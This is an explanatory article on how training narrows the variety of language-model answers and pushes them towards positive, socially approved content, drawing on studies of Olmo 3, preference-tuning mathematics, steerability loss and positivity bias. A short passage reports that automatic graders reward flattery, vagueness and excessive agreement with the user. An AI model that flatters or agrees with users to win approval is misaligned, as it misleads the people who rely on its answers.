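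The most detailed evidence comes from Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes the models' training data and intermediate versions. In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these versions on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, stories and questions on contested topics. All 13 descend from one base model with about 7 billion parameters. The Think models reason at length before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models go straight from text prediction to reward training, without example answers or preference tuning. The table shows the change in diversity of meaning at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

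| Line | Example answers | Preference tuning | Reward training | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost nearly all the diversity it would lose in the first stage of training. Its roughly 2.3 million example answers came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from the Think model produced by that stage and trained on about 2.2 million further examples from a wider set of sources, including three generations of GPT. It regained a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the example answers largely determines when the collapse happens. The comparison fits that explanation but does not rule out others. The Instruct examples also left out the reasoning and included requests to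 outside software, and a second round of training may restore some diversity whatever the data.

Training reduced variety in meaning much more than variety in wording. The average distance in meaning between two answers to the same prompt fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in Instruct. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones, and 16 from a finished model to about 1.8. On story prompts, a measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged by vocabulary alone, the finished model would seem more inventive, though some of the rise in varied phrasing may only mean that the base model repeated itself, as base models often do.

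Diversity fell most on questions about values. On PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes many contested topics, the Think line lost 78 per cent of the base model's diversity. It lost 79 per cent on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, though some narrowing towards the truth would be welcome there. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the losses to the two teachers, which could not represent the range of views that such questions call for.

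According to a classifier that detects contradictions, Think's answers on PRISM still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, even though their content was similar, while Instruct's no longer did. Think may have kept several positions on the same issue, or it may simply have been inconsistent, and this measure can't distinguish between the two.

### How preference tuning amplifies small differences

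In the classic form of preference tuning, developers use the raters' choices between answers to fit a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y). They then train the assistant to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. In mathematical terms, they look for the probabilities p(y) that maximise

Σ p(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here p₀(y) is the probability the model gave y before preference tuning, which developers usually measure after training it on example answers. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p and p₀ are the same and grows as they become more different. A larger β means a weaker pull towards the base model. Many papers write β for what is 1/β in this formula, so their small values correspond to large ones here.

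The solution takes two steps. Since r(y) equals (1/β) ln exp(βr(y)), the reward can go inside the logarithm, and the whole expression becomes

−(1/β) Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / [p₀(y) exp(βr(y))])

The terms in square brackets do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into probabilities and adds only a constant to the expression. What remains is a divergence with a minus sign in front, which is greatest when the divergence is zero. The optimum is therefore

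p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(βr(y)) / Z

Z cancels in the ratio of any two answers' probabilities, so the new odds between them are the old odds multiplied by exp(β × reward gap). The odds therefore change exponentially with the reward gap.

Suppose the base model answers a question about immigrants warmly 60 per cent of the time and critically 40 per cent, so the odds of a warm answer are 1.5 to 1. If the reward model scores the warm answer 0.2 higher, training multiplies those odds by exp(0.2β). At β = 10, the multiplier is 7.4, which raises the odds to 11 to 1 and the share of warm answers to 92 per cent. At β = 20, the multiplier is 55 and the share is 99 per cent.

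The usual reward model assumes that the share of raters who prefer one answer to another is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), so it would learn a gap of 0.2 if 55 per cent of raters preferred the warm answer to the critical one. That slim majority is enough to turn a 60/40 split into 92/8.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved the general result for a divided population. If a share s of raters prefers one of two answers, the optimum multiplies that answer's base probability by s to the power β. When the base model gives both answers equal probability and 80 per cent of raters prefer the first, the odds in favour of the first at β = 10 are 4 to the power 10, or about a million to one. The model then gives the majority's answer 99.9999 per cent of the time and almost never gives the answer preferred by the other 20 per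 cent. They say developers typically choose values of β between 10 and 100. The result also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model but has the same optimum.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the way the divergence penalty combines two incentives, one for varied output and one for text that the base model is likely to produce. A single setting controls the strength of both, so a developer who lets the model move further from the base model also weakens the incentive for variety.

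The same arithmetic applies to word choices that nobody has an opinion about. If 52 per cent of raters happen to pick one of two synonyms, the model will use it 69 per cent of the time at β = 10 and more than 99.9 per cent at β = 100. Over thousands of such choices, this would produce the stock vocabulary that readers recognise in model text.

The formula has limited explanatory power because it describes the end point of training, and developers usually stop before a model gets there. Some amplification is also useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in the data they used, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. Following the majority corrects mistakes when raters were careless, but it suppresses minority views when raters disagreed because their values differ. A reward model trained only on the raters' choices cannot distinguish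 between these cases.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, give some evidence that reward models handle such disagreement badly. They collected 31,250 human judgments on answers to open questions, 25 for each example. Reward models and model judges matched human judgments less closely when annotators disagreed about answers of comparable quality. A single score cannot record that half the readers loved an answer and the other half disliked it.

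### A taste for the familiar

Even when people agree about values, they may prefer text that resembles what they have read before. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias. They draw on psychological findings that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge statements that are easy to read as truer and better. A rater comparing hundreds of pairs of answers could well favor the answer in each pair that is easier to read.

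Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating, and measured how typical each answer was by the probability a base model gave it. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, whether the base model was Llama 3.1 405B or GLM 4.5.

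To see what this does in training, write the reward as r(y) = u(y) + α ln p₀(y), where u is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimum gives

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + αβ) × exp(βu(y))

If two answers are equally useful, the last factor cancels, and preference tuning without the bias would leave their odds unchanged. With α = 0.5 and β = 10, the bias raises the base odds to the sixth power, so a 60/40 split becomes 92/8. The effect resembles sampling whole answers at a very low temperature. Even a perfect reward model would not remove it, because the bias is in the judgments that the reward model is supposed to reproduce.

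Zhang, Yu and colleagues present the raters' bias as an alternative to explanations based on the training algorithm. But the two seem to act together, because the exponent contains the product of the raters' bias and the training pressure. A small bias that does little harm under gentle training can therefore do a lot under strong training.

The evidence for the direction of the bias is good, but the estimates of α (0.57 and 0.65, with a margin of 0.07) do not establish how large the exponent is in practice, because they use the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Equal correctness is also an imperfect control, because one of two correct answers may be clearer, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The bias towards typical text favours whichever kind of answer was more common, so it does not by itself determine whether the surviving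 answer is warm or critical.

Automatic graders could introduce the same bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that model judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable text when it acts as a judge. A model whose writing has narrowed therefore does not necessarily have equally narrow preferences as a grader, although it may still have the bias toward predictable text that it had before post-training.

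The amount of diversity that preference tuning removes varies between models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues followed Tulu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1 70B, and asked each version to continue poems. On a scale from 0 to 100, diversity of meaning fell by roughly half at each stage, from 45.4 in the base model to 20.8 after training on example answers and 10.8 after DPO. In the Olmo 3 study, DPO lowered diversity by 23 points in the Instruct line but only 4 in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little diversity left to lose. It had already been trained to imitate two teachers, which left its preferred and rejected answers close together, and DPO has little effect when the answers in a pair are nearly identical.

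Earlier studies disagreed about how training affects diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved diversity and DPO destroyed it. Skobelev and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced diversity in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. The Olmo 3 results explain much of this disagreement, because the effect of a training stage depends heavily on how the previous stage changed the model.

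### Rewards that a program can check

In reward training, a program checks whether the answer to a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(β). In theory, this kind of training should make wrong answers rare without changing the proportions among the correct ones.

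In practice, training spreads reward less evenly, because a model learns from a limited number of its own attempts and the method it already tries most often collects most of the reward. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this stage removed diversity from the Instruct line equal to 37 per cent of the base model's. The Think line regained a little diversity on most tasks, mainly code and summaries. Karouzos and colleagues point out that Olmo's reward training has no divergence penalty and suggest that this allowed Think to recover answers that earlier stages had suppressed.

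The RL-Zero models kept about 93 per cent of the base model's diversity, in large part because their training hardly changed their ordinary writing. None of the rewards concerned stories, and a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only half the time. They also improved much less than the other trained models, solving between 50 and 61 per cent of the GSM8K problems, against 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct. Their diversity is therefore not good evidence that reward training is harmless. The type of reward also matters, since the RL-Zero models rewarded for following instructions about format kept 99 per cent of the diversity and those rewarded for working code kept 88 per cent.

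### The chat format and the sampling settings

An assistant receives each message inside a template of markers that show where the user's turn ends and its own begins. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite evidence that these templates themselves reduce diversity, probably because the same markers surrounded the example answers in training and so cue the assistant's usual manner.

Karouzos and colleagues found little sign that written-out reasoning, another part of the format, narrows answers. When they made the Think models skip the reasoning by giving them an empty reasoning section, accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 points on harder geometry problems, but the diversity of the answers stayed about the same. Stories became slightly more varied, with average distance rising by 0.046, a small part of what training had removed. Mozo Quesada and colleagues likewise found that switching on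 a reasoning mode left the character names in models' stories as repetitive as before.

Sampling settings can only adjust the probabilities that training produced. According to *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, the model Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80 per cent of the time when asked for a random weekday. If that figure was measured at temperature 1, and the other four days were equally likely to be picked, the model would still pick Wednesday about half the time at temperature 2.

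Low temperatures add to uniformity, but raising the temperature does not bring back what the base model could write. A higher temperature increases the chance of an unsuitable token at every step, so the risk grows with the length of the answer. If each token has a 0.5 per cent chance of being nonsense, a 200-token answer has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one nonsense token. Slocum and colleagues saw similar failures when a DPO-trained model wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor. At ordinary temperatures, the model kept reusing the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. At temperature 1.4 the stories varied more, but some broke down into fragments of code and made-up words.

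### When a model can no longer argue the other side

A narrow default would matter less if users could override it by asking for another view. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested in October 2026 whether one-sided training also damages steerability, a model's ability to take a stated perspective when asked. They call a decline in this ability steerability loss, and the narrowing of ordinary answers default collapse.

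Dierking and colleagues used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six such differences, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, which gave 12 training runs per model. They used GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and kept all questions about work and family out of the training to see whether the effects would spread to new topics.

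When the models were trained on example answers, they chose the trained side on nearly all held-back questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This happened for both sides of all six differences, even where the model had first leaned the other way. The training used only multiple-choice questions, but the models also moved towards the trained side when they answered in their own words.

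Steerability declined more gradually. At first the models could answer for either side when told to, but as training went on they increasingly gave the trained side's answer whichever side the instruction named. The decline was greater with more training steps and, in preference tuning, with larger values of β. Steerability lasted longer in free-form answers. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, but further training weakened that ability too.

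The amplification formula predicts the first effect but not the second, because it treats each prompt separately. Under the formula, training on neutral questions should not affect the answer to a prompt that asks for the other side. But one network answers all prompts, and what it learns from some of them affects its answers to the rest.

Dierking and colleagues also tested whether the models were declining to express the other view or were unable to. They showed a model both answers and asked which one matched a given perspective. The models' ability to recognise the matching answer declined at about the same rate as steerability, and most failures to follow an instruction occurred on questions where the model also failed this recognition test. Outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures. The knowledge was probably not permanently lost, since brief training on recognition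 questions brought both abilities back above 90 per cent while largely preserving the default.

The experiment is deliberately extreme. No company trains an assistant on one side of a single value question, and commercial post-training mixes many aims. However, Dierking and colleagues cite some support from ordinary models. Sorensen and colleagues found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models on a broad set of tasks. The experiment adds evidence that the training itself can cause such a decline.

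### Why models from different companies resemble one another

Jiang and colleagues found that models trained by different companies also give similar answers, so switching assistants restores less variety than one might hope. They tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail, using 100 open-ended requests from real users and 50 answers per model to each request. For a single model, the average similarity of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between two different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but this baseline only helps interpret the scale, since answers to the same request should be more alike.

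When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models produced 1,250 answers that formed two groups in a two-dimensional plot. The larger group described time as a river and the smaller as a weaver. Such plots can make groups look tidier than they are, but some answers to other prompts shared exact wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" to advertise a range of phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

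Jiang and colleagues could not establish why different companies' models give similar answers, because most companies keep their training data secret. They suggest two possible causes: shared data suppliers and the spread of model-written text into training sets. The mechanisms described above make both more plausible and suggest a third. Companies train on much the same public text, so their base models probably have similar most likely answers. If raters everywhere prefer familiar text, preference tuning will make each model give those shared answers more often.

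Models can also be trained directly on other models' answers. An American institute trained Olmo 3, for instance, on example answers from Chinese models and from OpenAI's. Two assistants may therefore agree because they were trained on the same model's answers. In that case, their agreement is no more evidence that an answer is right or widely held than one assistant giving the same answer twice.

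### The lighthouse keeper in the training data

Researchers have traced at least one repeated pattern to particular training documents. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute to write a story, with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51 per cent, and 27 per cent had a character called Elias. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found similar repetition in a larger test of 20 models in four languages. On average, two characters picked at random from the same model's stories had a 7.3 per cent chance of sharing a name.

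Hamilton and Mimno first looked for the pattern in human writing. "Elias" occurs about 900 times as often in the models' stories (2,428 times per million words) as in a collection of contemporary novels (2.7 times per million). The name is also rare in the web text that Olmo 3 learned to predict. The pattern was most common in the stories used for Olmo's post-training, but even there only 3,053 of 78,958 stories, or about 3.9 per cent, contained one of the 11 words.

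| Stage of Olmo 3's post-training | Stories | Share with one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Preference tuning | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reward training | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Amplification could explain how so few documents came to dominate. Suppose 3.9 per cent of a model's stories were of this kind before preference tuning, and the reward model scored them 0.52 higher than the rest. At β = 10, they would make up about 88 per cent of its output after tuning. A gap of that size would arise if just 63 per cent of raters preferred the lighthouse story to the alternative. Nobody has measured the real gap, so this example shows only that a modest preference would be enough.

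Hamilton and Mimno speculate about a different reason why these stories prevailed. Much of the other fiction in the post-training data was fan fiction about copyrighted characters, crude humour or adult material. If developers train a model to avoid all of that, a gentle tale about a lighthouse keeper may be among the few safe options left.

Hamilton and Mimno matched words in the output to words in the training data, but they did not test whether Elias would disappear if the model were retrained without the 3,053 stories. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the work as tracing a pattern from the output back to its source. Hamilton and Mimno could also inspect the training data of only one of the four models. The other three may have learned the pattern from similar data or from text written by another model.

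### Removing errors and losing alternatives

A base model's varied output includes wrong sums, broken code and answers that wander off the subject. Some researchers have argued that training appears to reduce diversity mostly because it removes these bad answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring the fall in diversity among all answers, then among correct answers only. If the first fall were 0.10 and the second 0.06, for example, 60 per cent of the loss would be genuine narrowing and the rest would come from removing varied mistakes.

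The results differed by task, so both sides of the argument are right about some tasks. Genuine narrowing accounted for 83 per cent of the loss on instructions with strict format rules, 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics, 38 per cent on one set of programming problems and less than 10 per cent on another.

Losing variety can be a disadvantage even when nearly every answer is correct. A common way to improve accuracy is to draw several answers and take the most frequent. With 16 answers per problem on GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already at 93 per cent and partly because its answers were so alike that the extra ones added no independent evidence. On TruthfulQA, this method made every model less accurate, because the models tended to agree on the misconception the question was designed to test.

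Questions about social groups rarely have a correct answer to filter by, so it is hard to separate the loss of poor text from the loss of opinions. A model judge preferred the finished Think and Instruct models to the base model in more than 80 per cent of comparisons on PRISM, so some of the diversity they lost there was probably rambling or irrelevant text, but the comparisons don't measure how much of the rest was opinion.

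## Why model-written text leans positive

The answers that remain likely after training are mostly pleasant, partly because human language also tends to be positive. Narrowing the range of answers does not by itself explain this, since it could just as well favour hostile ones.

In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) collected the most common words from 24 bodies of text in 10 languages, including books, news, tweets, film subtitles and song lyrics. Native speakers rated how each word made them feel, from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 5 as neutral. Across about five million ratings, the median word scored above 5 in all 24 bodies of text. Rare words scored almost as high as common ones, so a few common pleasant words can't explain the result. Individual texts can still be bleak, and the endings of *Moby Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*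 both score low by the same kind of rating.

A model that reproduced human word use exactly would therefore still score above neutral. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* used questions about politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh. People scored 5.60 on average, which is 0.60 above neutral, and the models scored 5.99, only 0.39 higher than people.

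### Losing the low end of the scale

Leaving out negative opinions can make text both more positive and more uniform. Suppose people score the effect of newcomers on their town from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and a model gives 3s, 4s and 5s in the same proportions as people but never gives a 1 or a 2. The average rises from 3.2 to 3.86, even though the model gives no score higher than people gave. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, falls from 1.56 to 0.69.

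| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 3.2 | 1.56 |
| Same answers without 1s and 2s | 0% | 0% | 43% | 29% | 29% | 3.86 | 0.69 |
| Odds doubled at each step up | 2% | 6% | 18% | 25% | 49% | 4.14 | 1.04 |

Preference tuning usually changes the proportions of answers without removing any, as in the last row, where each score becomes twice as likely relative to the one below it. Under the amplification formula with β at 10, a reward gap of 0.07 per step produces this doubling. A reward model would learn that gap if 52 per cent of raters preferred the warmer of two neighbouring answers.

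On a subject that most people dislike, however, a mild push towards praise can make the answers more varied. If 90 per cent of people answer 1 and 10 per cent answer 5, the same doubling leaves 36 per cent of 1s and 64 per cent of 5s. The average rises from 1.4 to 3.56, but the variance also rises, from 1.44 to 3.69, because the model's answers are split more evenly than people's.

### Four kinds of positivity

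Researchers use the word "positive" for at least four properties of text, and an answer can have one without the others.

| Property | Invented answer about immigrants | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful wording | "The market is full of music and laughter now" | Word lists |
| Favourable judgement | "On balance, the town has gained" | Verdicts from a classifier or a reader |
| Socially approved answer | "I'm ashamed of how we treat them" | Survey options ranked from least to most kind |
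| Absence of hostility | "A tenth of residents come from abroad" | Counts of abuse, fear or disgust |

The answer about shame is gloomy but socially approved, and the one about the share of residents contains neither praise nor blame. Mixing up these properties makes the research look more contradictory than it is. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of earlier studies, reports that model text is consistently more neutral than human text, but that findings are mixed on whether its sentiment is more positive or more negative. In one study, news articles written by models contained less fear and anger than those written by people. In another, hotel reviews written by models were more emotional than people's. Neutral text looks positive when compared with hostile human writing, but flat when compared with enthusiastic human writing.

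Cheerful wording varies between models. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) scored sentences in that dialect from −1 to +1 with VADER, a sentiment tool based on a word list. The human sentences averaged 0.135, Gemma's 0.146, Llama's 0.160 and GPT-4o's 0.260. Only GPT-4o was far from the human average. Word lists can misjudge dialect, so the smaller gaps for Gemma and Llama are weak evidence of a difference from human writing.

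### Reviews that are always good

Models and people differ most in how favourably they judge things. Wu and colleagues took 742 books from the book review site Goodreads, with ten human reviews of each, and had models write up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier labelled each review positive or negative, and the researchers averaged the labels for each book.

| Writer | Books with an average above 0.95 |
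|---|---|
| People | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 trained further on example answers) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat (with preference tuning) | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

With yes-or-no verdicts and at most ten reviews per book, an average above 0.95 means that every review was positive. This strict test magnifies the difference between Llama 2 Chat's reviews and people's. If every review had the same chance of being positive, 2.8 per cent of books would pass when 70 per cent of reviews were positive, and 82.1 per cent would pass when 98 per cent were. On that assumption, Llama 2 Chat wrote almost no negative reviews, but it did not praise books thirty times as often as people did.

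The base model was close to the human reviewers, so its training text can't explain most of the gap. Wu and colleagues blame preference tuning most, because Llama 2 Chat had a higher share than Vicuna. But different developers trained the two models on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

Changing the sampling settings or the prompt did not make the reviews as varied as human ones. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat to write as one of ten named people, the share of books with only good reviews fell from 82.1 to 58.1 per cent, still about twenty times the human figure. At temperature 1.5 with no top-p limit, only about half of the model's reviews were coherent enough to use. Starting at a temperature of 10 and lowering it over the first 50 tokens did not restore the variety either. These models are old, but the results are consistent with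 later findings about temperature.

### Polite conversations

Simulated conversations are more cheerful than human ones and contain less open disagreement. For *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025), Bian, Han and colleagues had eight models play chatroom participants with different jobs or biographies, and compared the results with two collections of chats between paid volunteers. By VADER's sentiment scores, every model was more positive than people in both collections, except that OpenAI's GPT-o3 did not differ significantly from people in one of them.

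The models also used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did, and fewer emotional words overall. A conversation can therefore be more positive on average while expressing less emotion. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, the tone became more positive as the chatroom grew from five participants to 32. Bian and colleagues suggest that each polite message prompts another, but they had no human groups of those sizes for comparison.

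The comparison with human chats was imperfect because some of the models' conversations were about debate topics, while the people were discussing assigned reading or getting to know a stranger. That difference probably does not explain the gap, since debates should produce more disagreement than small talk.

The Bangladesh study shows more clearly what positive wording can leave out. Compared with people, the models used "harmony", "rights" and "support" more often and "violence", "corruption" and "criticism" less often. Some of the questions concerned coups, an assassination and violence between religious communities, which are hard to discuss fully without negative words. "Liberation" also raised the models' score, though it may often have been part of the name of the country's Liberation War rather than praise.

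### Socially approved answers to survey questions

A multiple-choice survey can test for positivity without relying on vocabulary. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 406 questions from three large social surveys and a study of decisions about risk. They gave each model the demographic profiles of real respondents, had it answer as each person, and compared its answers with the respondents' own.

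They sorted the questions into six categories and ranked each question's N options from least to most benevolent. If F(i) is the share of the model's answers that chose option i and G(i) is the share of people's, the bias score is

Σ (i/N) × F(i) − Σ (i/N) × G(i)

Suppose that people's answers to a four-option question split 20, 30, 30 and 20 per cent, from least to most benevolent, and the model's split 15, 25, 35 and 25. The people's weighted average is 0.625 and the model's is 0.675, so the bias score is 0.05. This is the same shift as if one respondent in five had moved up by one option.

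Li and colleagues describe results for 18 models, but their main table lists 23. Averages over all 23 are as follows.

| Category | Models more benevolent than people | Average bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Harm aversion | 22 of 23 | 0.068 |
| Social desirability | 23 of 23 | 0.062 |
| Fairness optimism | 17 of 23 | 0.012 |
| Prosociality (willingness to help others) | 17 of 23 | 0.011 |
| Benevolent interpretation | 14 of 23 | 0.005 |
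| Emotional softening | 10 of 23 | 0.004 |

Li and colleagues' averages for 18 models are very similar for the two largest shifts (0.066 for harm aversion and 0.059 for social desirability) and close to zero for emotional softening (0.001). The discrepancy therefore does not affect the main finding, but it does make their totals unreliable, such as their count of 83 positive scores out of 108. The full table has 103 positive scores out of 138.

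The shift is very consistent but small, about a quarter of a step on a four-option question even for harm aversion and social desirability. Survey respondents tend to present themselves in a good light, so the human answers were probably already too flattering, and the models' answers were more so. Emotional softening showed almost no overall shift, and more than half of the models scored slightly below people on it, so a model can choose socially approved answers without toning down emotion.

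Li and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese open models. Tuning raised the average bias score at four of five sizes, most in the largest, and lowered it slightly at 3 billion parameters. Within the Qwen3 family, the bias grew with size, from near the human level at 0.6 billion parameters to clearly above it at 32 billion. Across all families, however, models that scored better on a general knowledge test had slightly less bias, so larger or more capable models are not always more benevolent. The evidence that post-training causes the shift is fairly good for Qwen2.5 but indirect for the other models.

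Reasoning before answering reduced the bias in all three models that Li and colleagues tested with and without it, most strongly in the categories where the bias had been largest. Bian and colleagues similarly found that GPT-o3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model were less positive in conversation than the other six models. Reasoning did not remove the shift entirely in either study. Nobody has shown why it helps. It may lead the model to use more of the respondent's profile, or the training that teaches a model to reason may also weaken its usual manner.

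In the hardest test, Li and colleagues gave three models profiles rewritten to make the respondents antisocial, selfish and tolerant of harm. The models' answers about fairness, other people's motives and emotion became less benevolent. But their scores on social desirability, prosociality and harm aversion never fell below the average for ordinary people, and some rose slightly. People who fit these profiles should score well below average on those measures.

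Li and colleagues conclude that the models have lost some of their ability to imitate less benevolent people. Their test does not establish a loss, because they did not give the same profiles to base models, which might also have failed. A loss is plausible, though, because in experiments by Dierking and colleagues on one-sided training, models gradually lost the ability to answer for the side that training had opposed.

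### What base models already do

If developers' filtering of the training text made models more positive, base models would lean positive before any post-training, and in some respects they do. In *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024) had six base models continue *New York Times* articles from the headline and first three words. A classifier labelled 10.8 per cent of the journalists' opening paragraphs as fearful and 9.4 per cent as disgusted. The models' figures were 8.3 to 9.3 per cent for fear and 7.2 to 8.3 per cent for disgust.

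Text from all six models expressed more joy than the journalists' text, but also more sadness. It contained less of some harsher emotions without being more cheerful overall. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suspect this is because developers removed toxic material from the training text, but they did not test this by varying the filter. The sampling settings may also have contributed, because a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 favour the most common kinds of sentence, and over half of the journalists' paragraphs were neutral.

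Models trained on different text differ in tone. According to *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025), models trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, tended to write more positively about every ethnic group than Wikipedia does, while models trained on the paper's own dataset stayed more neutral. Wikipedia aims for a neutral tone, so ordinary writing may seem positive by comparison, but that can't explain why the two groups of models differ.

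Published writing is also selective even before it is filtered. When Bian and colleagues had models invent characters for the chatrooms, between 27 and 62 per cent of the characters were professionals, compared with 10 per cent of the world's workers. Farm workers and labourers make up 40 per cent of the world's workers but were at most 6 per cent of the characters. Books have the same imbalance. In a large collection, professionals accounted for 52 per cent of the mentions of occupations, and farm workers and labourers for under 2 per cent. A model can therefore learn a flattering picture of society just by imitating what people publish.

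The strongest evidence that post-training is not the only cause comes from a test of how favourably models judge. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Qwen3.5 model assess 327 research proposals that experts had already rated. Both versions recognised about 93 per cent of the sound proposals but only 19 per cent of the weak ones. Tuning made almost no difference, in sharp contrast to the book reviews. One possible reason is that a base model from 2026 was probably trained on a great deal of text written by AI assistants, while Llama 2 was trained on very little.

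These favourable verdicts were also easy to reverse. Under a much harsher prompt, the base model identified 98.7 per cent of the weak proposals but only 3.4 per cent of the sound ones, while the tuned model identified 89.3 per cent and 17.2 per cent. The prompt had mostly changed each model's default verdict, without making either model better at telling good work from bad.

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose money, from −50 to +50, and found a similar imbalance. A base version of Llama 3.1 rated a £5 gain at about +41 and a £5 loss at about −32, while people in similar experiments give gains and losses about equally strong ratings. Most of the post-trained models also rated gains further from zero than losses. Marks and Vollberg treat the base model result as preliminary. In the two models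 they studied most closely, the imbalance disappeared or reversed when the model rated all the amounts together, so it depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

### Raters who like pleasant text

Preference tuning can add to any positive lean in the base model if raters prefer pleasant answers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked people to compare four-line poems on four subjects by the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and two tuned versions. The tuned models' poems described coffee as "a soothing friend", while the base model's described neurotransmitters going insane. On all four subjects, the base model won for originality and the tuned models won for pleasantness.

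People tended to prefer pleasant poems (a rank correlation of 0.34), while originality made almost no difference (−0.08). The 0.34 correlation is modest, and four subjects are too few for a firm estimate, but training amplifies small preferences. Bian and colleagues found the same tendency in PRISM and UltraFeedback, two widely used collections of rated answers, where preferred answers were on average more positive than rejected ones. They point out that this is only a correlation. The more positive answers may also have been more useful.

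Reward models may also favor positive text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that they gave higher scores to words with positive sentiment. However, the prompt asked for the "greatest thing ever", which weakens this evidence because a positive word was a better answer.

Automatic graders can also favour things that people do not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered answers to exaggerate one of five features, including vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the choices of preference models and −0.12 with those of people. Some of the flattery and vagueness in assistants' answers may therefore come from graders that misjudge what people like, rather than from people's own preferences. The averages cover all five features, so they do not show the effect of agreement with the user alone.

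### Safety training and selfish characters

A preference for pleasant text explains favorable reviews and cheerful conversations better than it explains the survey results. In the surveys, the models shifted most on harm and social approval, which are closer to the aims of safety training. They hardly shifted on the softening of emotion. Fiction is another test, because a villain's cruelty is part of the task and harms nobody.

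Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A language model checked each performance against the character's description and deducted points for inconsistencies. The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for selfish ones and 2.62 for villains.

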